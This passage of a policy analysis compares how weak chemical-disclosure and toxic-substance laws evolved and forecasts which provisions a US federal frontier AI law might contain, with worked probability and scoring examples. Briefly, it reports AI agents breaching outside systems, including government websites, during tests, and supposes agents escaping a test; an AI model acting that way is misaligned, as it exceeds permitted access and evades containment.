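The case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's own safety documents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight but lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI had published that framework voluntarily before SB 53 existed. But SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop such a promise quietly, because a large developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and explain the reason.

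## What happens to weak laws afterwards

California's frontier law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to state officials, but legislators can still amend the law. Supporters of compromise see a weak law as a base to build on, because it creates an agency, data and people with a reason to defend it. Critics reply that it lets legislators treat the problem as solved and reassures the public without protecting them. Two American chemical laws, both administered by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), support one view each.

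### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Congress created it in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) describes a weak start. The EPA saw the inventory as burdensome paperwork, and manufacturers persuaded Congress to limit which chemicals and industries it covered. Companies could estimate their releases, and outsiders rarely checked the figures.

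Most later changes made it stronger, as EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* records:

| Year | Change | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Reports must also cover recycling and waste treatment | Congress |
| 1994 | 286 more chemicals and chemical categories, for over 600 in all | EPA |
| 1997 | Seven more industries, including mining and electric power | EPA |
| 1999–2001 | Lower reporting thresholds for lead and other long-lasting toxic chemicals | EPA |
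| 2006 | More factories may use a shorter, less detailed form | EPA |
| 2009 | 2006 change reversed | Congress |
| 2019 | Over 150 "forever chemicals" (PFAS), through a defense bill | Congress |
| 2021 | 29 individual sterilization plants | EPA |

EPA could make many of these changes without a new law. Anyone can also petition it to add or remove a chemical. Industry petitions got titanium dioxide off the list in 1988, and New York's governor and an environmental group got others added in 1993.

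The data attracted users who then defended the program. Journalists ranked companies by pounds released, environmental groups put the figures online by neighborhood, and large firms such as Monsanto promised deep cuts. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. This drop is weaker evidence of better health than its size suggests, because the figures are company estimates and some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others.

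### Which laws gain supporters

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law changes the politics that later determine whether it lasts. Social Security, for example, gave older Americans a benefit to defend and the income to be politically active. Eric Patashnik contrasts airline deregulation, which lasted partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it, with the 1986 tax reform. That reform gave few organized groups a reason to protect it, and Congress soon began adding tax breaks again.

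A disclosure law pays no benefits, so it has to be defended by people other than benefit recipients. Fung and colleagues compared six American cases. One was the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which required banks to report where they made loans. It passed the Senate 47 to 45. At first, banks did not have to report borrowers' race or the applications they rejected, and anyone who wanted the data had to ask each bank for it.

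A second law, in 1977, made banks' lending in poor neighborhoods a factor in whether regulators approved their mergers. Community groups could then use the data to bargain with a bank that wanted to merge. In 1980 Congress created a central source for the data, and in 1989 it required reporting on race, income and rejected applications. Banks' lending and investment commitments under the 1977 law rose from $8.8 billion in 1977–91 to over $1 trillion in 1992–2000, though a wave of mergers also gave community groups more chances to bargain.

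In 1959 Congress required labor unions to disclose their finances, but disclosure hardly improved over the next 40 years. To see the records, members had to visit a government reading room or order copies by mail, and few unions contained organized groups independent of their leaders. The law covered 13 million members, but the Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests for the records in 1997.

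Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws improve when organized groups use the information, the measures are simple and comparable, and some of the companies gain from disclosure. They studied six cases, too few to establish how often disclosure laws improve. Their later book on eighteen policies, *Full Disclosure* (2007), found such laws "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

Frontier AI laws meet two of these conditions fairly well. The Midas Project and other groups already read safety frameworks closely, and some developers support disclosure. But the laws lack a simple measure like pounds of chemicals released. Financial reporting had a similar problem. Congress gave regulators power over accounting standards in 1934, but it took about 40 years to establish an authoritative body to set them. Standards for adequacy audits of AI developers could also take a long time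 to develop.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 looked stronger than the inventory, because it let EPA order tests of industrial chemicals and ban dangerous ones. But EPA often needed evidence that a chemical posed a risk before it could make a company test it. Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, told Congress that about 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Thirty years later, EPA had required tests for only about 200. Issuing a testing rule could take two to ten years.

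Restricting a chemical was harder still. EPA had to show with substantial evidence that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", then choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. According to ELR's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), EPA spent ten years on a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products, its first attempt to ban a substance under this power. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in 1991. As of 2009, EPA had not completed another restriction under the same section. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the act a "dead letter".

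The act also hid how little EPA knew. Stephenson reported that 85 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained no health or safety test data, and about 95 percent contained something the company claimed was confidential. Because there was a federal safety law, shoppers might reasonably have assumed that someone had tested the chemicals in products such as sofas.

GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1994 that EPA officials considered the legal threshold very high, but Congress did not overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) until 2016. The states did a lot to bring about the overhaul. The original act overrode state rules on a chemical only after EPA had acted on that chemical, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* explains. Because EPA rarely acted, states were free to write their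 own rules. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) describes how the growing patchwork of state rules raised companies' costs and made them want a national law. The industry's account, the American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, also mentions the patchwork, along with falling public confidence.

The 2016 law dropped the "least burdensome" test. It also gave EPA enforceable deadlines and money from industry fees, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026). In exchange, states lost some authority. Congress is now considering a similar trade on AI, but chemical companies agreed to theirs only after states had spent years regulating. If the 1976 act had blocked state rules from the start, the companies would have had much less reason to accept a stronger federal law.

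Some of the Toxic Substances Control Act's original weakness remains. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court faulted EPA for, among other things, lacking "substantial evidence", a standard Congress wrote into the act fifty years ago. Advocates who accept a weak bill should therefore look closely at its burden of proof.

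### Compliance on paper

A vague law can also make it harder for injured people to win in court. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when a law doesn't define compliance, organizations create policies and offices that signal compliance, and judges gradually accept these as evidence of it. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,024 federal job discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such evidence.

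In one case, a company's harassment policy told an employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court recognized the flaw but ruled for the company anyway, because "any reasonable policy will do". Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how such reasoning relates to the outcome in 989 opinions. Their model estimates a coefficient of −1.10 for each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without examining whether it was adequate. That multiplies the employee's odds of at least a partial win by

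*e*^−1.10 = 0.33.

An employee with a 43 percent chance, the average in the sample, has odds of 0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75. Multiplying by 0.33 gives odds of 0.25, or a 20 percent chance. A policy that the judge examined and found adequate multiplies the odds by 0.30, which is only slightly worse for the employee.

Judges might cite a company's policies because they have already decided that the employee's case is weak. The pattern holds among opinions by the same judge, so differences between judges don't explain it, though differences between cases still could. The link is therefore convincing, but the size of the causal effect is uncertain.

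A court could treat a published safety framework the same way, as a sign that the developer took reasonable care. But in California's lawsuit, the attorney general is using OpenAI's framework against the company. Whether a framework helps or hurts the developer may depend on how specific its promises are. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that employers held accountable for meeting hiring goals on a timetable promoted more women and minorities into management, while diversity training did little.

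### Expiry and review dates

Legislators sometimes use a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless they renew it, to keep a weak law from staying unchanged. If they do nothing, the law ends, which is what its opponents want. Congress let the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, so opponents won without passing a repeal. The mortgage disclosure law was originally due to expire in 1980, but it had organized supporters by then, and the law that extended it also created the central source of data.

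The 2016 chemicals law put an end date on EPA's power to collect fees. Such a deadline can help those who want to strengthen the law or those who want to weaken it. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate in August not to weaken the law. In November, Aidala wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that Congress might still renew the fee power before January, probably without larger changes to the law.

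A federal AI law would be better for safety if the expiry date applied to preemption, as in the June draft, rather than to the safety duties. If Congress then did nothing, states would regain their powers, and companies that wanted to avoid this would have to offer something in return for renewing preemption. If the duties expired instead, those companies could wait for them to lapse. A fixed review date is safer than an expiry date because the law stays in force, but nothing obliges legislators to act on the review.

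### What separates growth from stagnation

The two chemical laws are useful to compare because the same agency administered both and they covered many of the same companies. The table shows them beside the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Condition | Toxics Release Inventory | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976–2016 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| States can go further | Yes | Mostly, because EPA rarely acted | Not on disclosure, audits or incident reporting |
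| Agency can tighten the rules | Yes | In theory, with a heavy burden of proof | In part |
| Thresholds can move both ways | Yes | Seldom moved | No, they can only rise |
| Data are public | Yes, for each factory | Often confidential | Frameworks and model reports |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of design, because reporting a chemical usually costs a company less than losing the right to sell it. Frontier AI laws mostly require disclosure, so the inventory is the closer model.

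States' freedom to go further probably matters most, because it lets legal requirements expand without the consent of Congress. California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. California later extended its law to cover medical records and passwords. Illinois used California's frontier AI law as a template and added audits in less than a year.

Agency power is less dependable because agencies can also use it to weaken a law, as EPA did with its shorter form in 2006. *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to undo another delay to EPA's reporting rule for forever chemicals. Only one Republican supported the attempt. Colorado's repeal also shows that a law can lose its main duties before it gains any defenders.

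### Whether to accept a weak bill

The best argument for refusing a weak law is that public attention is scarce. Safety laws often pass after a disaster or scandal, and a weak one lets legislators claim success until the next. The 1976 chemicals act, for example, took 40 years to fix. But refusing a weak law may mean getting no law at all. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that hospital errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. Within months, disputes over public disclosure and over lawsuits had stalled them, and by 2002 there was still no national reporting system. And no one knows whether a stronger chemicals act would have passed if the 1976 one had failed.

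The best argument for accepting a weak law is that it can pass when a strong one cannot, and its users can then improve it. If one senator had switched sides in 1975, the mortgage disclosure vote would have been a tie, so a more demanding bill would probably have failed. The counterargument is that this law grew because community groups had both the data and a way to use them against banks. Union members, whose own law stagnated, had neither.

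A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *s* be the yearly value of a strong law and *w* the yearly value of the weak one. Let *p* be the yearly chance of getting the strong law after refusing the weak one, and *q* the chance after accepting it. The average wait is 1/*p* years after refusal and 1/*q* after acceptance. Each year of waiting costs *s* without any law and *s* − *w* with the weak one, so accepting is better if

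(*s* − *w*)/*q* < *s*/*p*, or *q*/*p* > 1 − *w*/*s*.

If the weak law achieves 30 percent of what the strong one would, advocates should accept it unless doing so reduces the yearly chance of the strong law passing by more than 30 percent, such as from 10 percent to below 7 percent. If accepting the weak law makes the strong one more likely, as the inventory's history suggests it can, advocates should accept any weak law that does some good.

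Urgency also favors accepting. Suppose there is a yearly chance *d* that it becomes too late for any law to help. The condition becomes

(*q* + *d*)/(*p* + *d*) > 1 − *w*/*s*.

With *p* at 10 percent, *q* at 5 percent and *d* at zero, the left side is 0.5, and advocates should refuse a law worth 30 percent of the strong one. If *d* is 20 percent, the left side rises to 0.83, and they should accept the same law. So people who expect dangerous AI systems soon have more reason to take a weak law than people who expect them in decades.

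But *w* must include the loss of any state protections that the law removes. It is probably positive for a weak federal floor, but a permanent ceiling could make it negative. In that case, accepting the weak law makes sense only if doing so raises the chance of a strong law enough to make up for the loss, and the history of the chemicals act suggests that a ceiling would lower that chance.

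## A forecast, provision by provision

Whether to accept a weak bill depends partly on what a stronger one could realistically contain. The forecasts below concern a US federal frontier law, meaning a statute enacted by the end of 2028 that puts at least one binding safety duty on frontier developers. They are evidence-based judgments rather than results from a statistical model, and a well-informed forecaster could easily differ by ten percentage points on most of them.

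### From bill to working provision

A provision protects nobody if legislators repeal it before it begins, so the earlier formula needs a third term:

P(takes effect) = P(law enacted) × P(in the law, given enactment) × P(not repealed or hollowed out first).

A provision is hollowed out if it remains law but can no longer achieve its purpose. For example, the FRONTIER Act's adequacy audits would never start if the Commerce Department licensed no verifiers. If a provision depends on three conditions, and each has a 70 percent chance of being met, it has only a 34 percent chance of taking effect.

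### Estimates from three state laws

The three state frontier laws are a natural starting point for the second term. All three require a published safety framework, but three cases can't justify a forecast of 100 percent. A standard correction, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for small samples, is

estimate = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *k* is the number of laws with the provision and *n* is the number of laws. It assumes that, before anyone looked at the laws, every inclusion rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that three laws all include a framework is *r*³, and the chance that a fourth does too is *r*⁴. Averaging each over all possible rates gives 1/4 and 1/5, so the chance that the fourth law follows the first three is

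(1/5) / (1/4) = 0.8.

| Provision | State laws with it | Estimate | Estimate after allowing for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Incident reporting | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Annual compliance audit | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Duty of care | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Private suits by harmed people | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

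These estimates are very imprecise. Under the same assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate for audits is between 10 and 75 percent.

The last column adjusts for New York and Illinois having copied much of California's text. With the invented correlation of 0.5 used earlier, three laws carry as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. The column scales *k* down in the same proportion, which pulls every estimate toward 50 percent. The estimate for private suits rises because the three laws deserve less weight, not because copying makes such suits more likely. Other evidence, such as the lack of a general right to sue in nineteen state privacy laws, deserves more weight.

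Adding more documents improves the forecast less than it seems to, because the documents are not independent. CSIS found that four measures recur in all nine frameworks it compared: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. The nine were six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Nine out of nine gives an estimate of 10/11, or 91 percent, but some of the same people shaped several of these documents. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code.

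CSIS also counted the measures in each document rather than those that survived, and its six state bills include the vetoed SB 1047 and two bills that had not passed. Companies voluntarily accepted these four measures in Seoul, which is the better reason to expect them in a federal law. The state laws mainly list risk assessment and mitigation as topics that a framework must cover, so the forecast includes them in the framework. By contrast, CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

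### Markets and expert surveys

Questions on forecasting sites are mostly about whether a law will pass, not what it will contain. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* asked whether the act would become law before February 7, 2026. The pooled forecast of the site's users at one point jumped from 31 to 59 percent in a day. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, so the answer was yes. But the answer would have been the same with or without the bill's most demanding provision, a bar on unsafe releases, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped a safety advocate predict whether that provision would survive.

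Forecasting sites did well on two federal questions. Good Judgment Open users gave the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws a 3 percent chance of passing the Senate, which rejected it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's final forecast gave a 1 percent chance that federal legislation substantively regulating AI would be enacted before 2026, and none was. Both questions were fairly easy, though, because predicting that Congress will do nothing is usually right.

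Prices on the questions about 2026 fell during the first half of the year. On Kalshi, where people bet real money, the chance of a federal law restricting AI by January 1, 2027, fell from 32 percent in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, to 17 percent by June 3, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. A similar question on Polymarket stood at 27 percent on April 25, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, where traders use play money, the price fell from 38 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in March 2026.

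Some of that decline only reflects the shrinking time left to act. According to Quiver Quantitative, Kalshi's version of the question for 2025 stood at 6 percent that December, when Congress had only a month left. All these prices also predate the FRONTIER Act, the attack on Hugging Face and the midterms, so they are poor guides to 2027.

The prediction markets' rules are an even bigger problem. Kalshi's question resolves yes only if a law forbids AI products, limits how companies train them, bars certain uses or restricts international trade in them. A law made up of safety frameworks, incident reports and audits might not count, while a narrow export ban would. Polymarket's question is labeled as being about an "AI safety bill", but its rules have a similar gap. Manifold's preemption question is broader and would count even a limited override like the FRONTIER Act's.

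Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* is the closest thing to a market on provisions. In October 2025, its 21 traders gave "increased liability" for AI harms a 23 percent chance of becoming law by January 3, 2027, down from 47 percent that April. The chance of limits on AI models above a certain size stayed at 13 percent. These numbers combine the chance that a law passes with the chance that it contains the provision. "Increased liability" could also mean a duty of care or a private right of action. There appears to be no separate market on audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protection.

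There is just as little expert opinion on individual provisions. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts judged 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more skeptical as the rounds went on. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely soon and that progress might come from states and voluntary measures, which is roughly what happened over the next two years.

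AI forecasting systems may fill some of this gap, since they could produce an estimate for every clause of every bill with little effort. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and these include the chance that a provision is in a law, given that one passes.

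### Will Congress pass a law?

The most optimistic forecast is Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Writing the morning after the midterms, he thought Democrats might end up with 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. He expected a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

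That timetable looks too fast. The Senate negotiators had published no text when their talks stalled, and the new committee chairs must first decide which bill to start from. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

President Trump's veto is the larger obstacle (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Even with the seats Hashim projected, an override would need votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. Trump's position is hard to predict. In September he called AI safety warnings a "hoax", then signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI executives on September 29 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He could cite the accord as a first step toward a law or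 as evidence that no law is needed.

A reasonable estimate is a 60 percent chance that both chambers pass the same frontier bill by the end of 2028, and a 70 percent chance that it then becomes law. The second number is fairly high because congressional leaders seldom spend months on a bill that the president is sure to veto, and because they could attach it to a defense bill he wants to sign. Together these give

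0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or about 40 percent.

This forecast is somewhat above the rate in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study, where policy changed on about three in ten issues within two years. The incidents of 2026 and the size of the Democratic majorities justify the increase, but Trump's veto keeps the forecast below 50%.

### The forecast

Each percentage in the table is the chance that a federal frontier AI law, if Congress enacts one, will contain that provision in some form. A heavily diluted version still counts, so the third column describes how the provision would probably be diluted.

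| Provision | Chance, given enactment | Likely diluted form | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 95% | No standard for how good it must be | Low to medium: officials can hold a company to its promises, but vague promises are safer for the company |
| Model report | 90% | Redacted summaries | Low: it reveals which tests a company ran, not whether they were enough |
| Incident reporting | 90% | Covers only incidents that hurt someone | High if it includes near misses; otherwise low |
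| Civil penalties | 90% | Low cap per violation | Medium: other duties need them, but the largest companies can afford small fines |
| Compliance audit | 75% | Late start; developer chooses the auditor | Medium: it catches skipped tests, but the auditor wants repeat business |
| Whistleblower protection | 65% | Safety staff only, with no rewards | Medium: employees see problems that outsiders can't |
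| Emergency order | 60% | Government must first prove imminent risk in court | High, though officials may rarely use it |
| Ceiling on state safety laws | 60% | Limited subjects, or an end date | Negative: it stops states from improving on a weak law |
| Adequacy audit | 40% | A few developers; no penalty for a bad result | Medium to high: it tests the framework itself, but agreed standards are missing |
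| Duty of care | 20% | A duty to have "reasonable policies" | High: it covers dangers that no checklist mentions, before anyone is hurt |
| Private suits | 5% | Fixed damages for narrow violations | Low to medium: injury law already covers most serious harm |

Frameworks, model reports and incident reporting get higher probabilities than the three state laws alone would justify, because both published drafts of the FRONTIER Act contain them. The probability for compliance audits rises from about 40 percent to 75 percent, because they are also in both drafts and two leading developers supported them in Illinois. If Illinois's audits start on schedule in January 2028, it will also be harder to argue that nobody can do them. The probability isn't higher because California and New York both dropped audits.

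Emergency orders depart furthest from the state record, since none of the three state laws includes one. But deciding when an AI model threatens the whole country is more naturally a federal job, and the FRONTIER Act, the Senate talks and Anthropic's draft all included some power to stop a dangerous model. Opponents would probably try to weaken that power by requiring a court's approval first.

The July bill probably lost its whistleblower protection because of committee jurisdiction, so Democratic chairs could restore it. But the protection could also pass as a separate employment bill, which would leave it out of the frontier law.

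The duty of care stays at 20 percent because two pieces of evidence roughly cancel out. Senate negotiators from both parties discussed such a duty for AI developers, even though no state's final law included one. But the House weakened a similar duty in the Kids Online Safety Act. Private suits fall to 5 percent because none of the bipartisan drafts included a general right to sue, and any bill will need Republican votes in the Senate.

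A ceiling on state laws has an estimated 60 percent chance of surviving, even though Democrats will control both chambers, because it is the most valuable thing they can offer Trump in exchange for his signature.

Multiplying these numbers together would not give a sound forecast of a whole bill, because sponsors trade one provision for another.

For the third term, the main danger is delay, as with Colorado's main duties and the EU's high-risk rules. Reporting duties that begin within months should be fairly safe, at perhaps 90 percent. Adequacy audits deserve about 70 percent, because they depend on an agency that could stall. The overall chances of taking effect, which for some provisions could happen after 2028, are then

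incident reporting: 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 32 percent, and

adequacy audit: 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 11 percent.

Most of the risk to incident reporting comes from Congress passing nothing. An adequacy audit would probably fail even if Congress passed a law.

### Two ways the forecast could change

A major AI incident could change both whether a law passes and what it contains. Suppose that "major" means at least ten deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that such an incident has a 15 percent chance of happening before Congress passes a law or 2028 ends. If it raised the chance of a law from 40 to 65 percent, incidents would come before

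(0.15 × 0.65) / 0.40 = 24 percent

of the possible frontier laws, or about a quarter. Without an incident, the chance of a law would be about 36 percent.

The events of September 2026 are a reason not to forecast above 65 percent. As Lau and colleagues describe, companies disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests. An Anthropic researcher's resignation over extinction risk went viral, and the company's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Congress still passed nothing, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. However, nobody had died, and victims' families have strongly influenced the debates over child safety.

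A second possibility is a preemption-first deal, in which bargaining starts from a demand for a ceiling on state laws. Before the midterms, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* judged that such bargaining would most likely produce no law, because a deal acceptable to everyone might not exist. Democrats are now in a stronger position but may be less willing to bargain.

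The table shows how each route would change what a law contains. It gives an incident-driven law a weight of 25 percent, a preemption-first deal 35 percent and other routes 40 percent. A preemption deal struck after a major incident counts as incident-driven.

| Provision | Main forecast | After a major incident | Preemption-first deal | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
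| Compliance audit | 75% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Whistleblower protection | 65% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Emergency order | 60% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Ceiling on state safety laws | 60% | 45% | 100% | 35% |
| Adequacy audit | 40% | 60% | 25% | 45% |
| Duty of care | 20% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Private suits | 5% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

The main forecast is the weighted average of the other three columns, rounded to the nearest five points. For the duty of care, this is

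0.25 × 35 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.40 × 20 = 20 percent.

An incident should help emergency orders most, because people would ask why nobody had the power to stop the model. Agents escaping from a test would also strengthen the case for containment rules, whereas a biological attack would focus attention on who can use a model and for what. Neither incident would do much to help provisions that allow private lawsuits.

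The compliance audit is the provision that deserves the most attention in a preemption-first deal. If the federal ceiling on state rules covered audits, as the FRONTIER Act's would, there would be a 40 percent chance of a law that ended Illinois's audit duty without replacing it. Safety advocates should be much more willing to trade away state rules on a subject if the federal law regulates that subject.

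### Scoring the forecast

The wording of a forecasting question matters nearly as much as the probability, because a forecast that nobody can score is easy to defend afterward. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025, but the Court has not ruled, so the review calls the prediction "partially resolved". Splitting the prediction into two questions would have avoided this.

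The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question is a better model. It counted only laws that explicitly named AI and created binding requirements, and it excluded executive orders, research funding and general technology laws. The three questions below follow that approach, and each tests one term of the formula.

1. **Will a federal frontier law pass by December 31, 2028?** The statute must require at least one private AI developer to publish safety information, report incidents, undergo outside audits or limit a model's release. It must define the models or developers it covers by computing power, capability, revenue or spending, and back the duty with a penalty or court order. Voluntary agreements and laws solely about deepfakes or child safety do not count. Forecast: 40 percent.

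2. **If so, will the text as signed require compliance audits?** At least one developer must have to hire or accept an outside auditor, at least every two years, to check whether it followed its safety framework. A duty to disclose whether it uses auditors does not count. If no frontier law passes by the deadline, nobody scores the question. Forecast: 75 percent.

3. **Will Illinois's annual audit duty be in force on January 1, 2028?** The answer is no if the state has repealed or postponed the duty, a federal statute has overridden it, or a court order stops the state from enforcing it. Forecast: 80 percent.

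The third forecast is 79 percent, the product of a 90 percent chance of escaping federal preemption, a 92 percent chance that Illinois does not change the date and a 95 percent chance of no court order. It will also be the first of the three to be settled, unless Congress acts sooner.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

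Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If Illinois's audits are in force, a forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if they are not, it scores 0.64. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On the RAISE Act, the one-day jump from 31 to 59 percent improved Good Judgment Open's eventual score from 0.47 to 0.17.

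The score rewards honesty because exaggerated confidence costs more on average than it gains. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60 percent chance can expect a score of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

by saying so. Claiming 90 percent instead would raise the expected score to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

If a frontier law passes, all eleven rows of the main forecast can be scored the same way. Their average Brier score should be about 0.15 if the probabilities are well judged. A score above 0.25 would be worse than forecasting 50 percent for every row. But all eleven outcomes would come from one law, so a single unexpected bargain could make several forecasts wrong at once, and luck could account for much of a good score.
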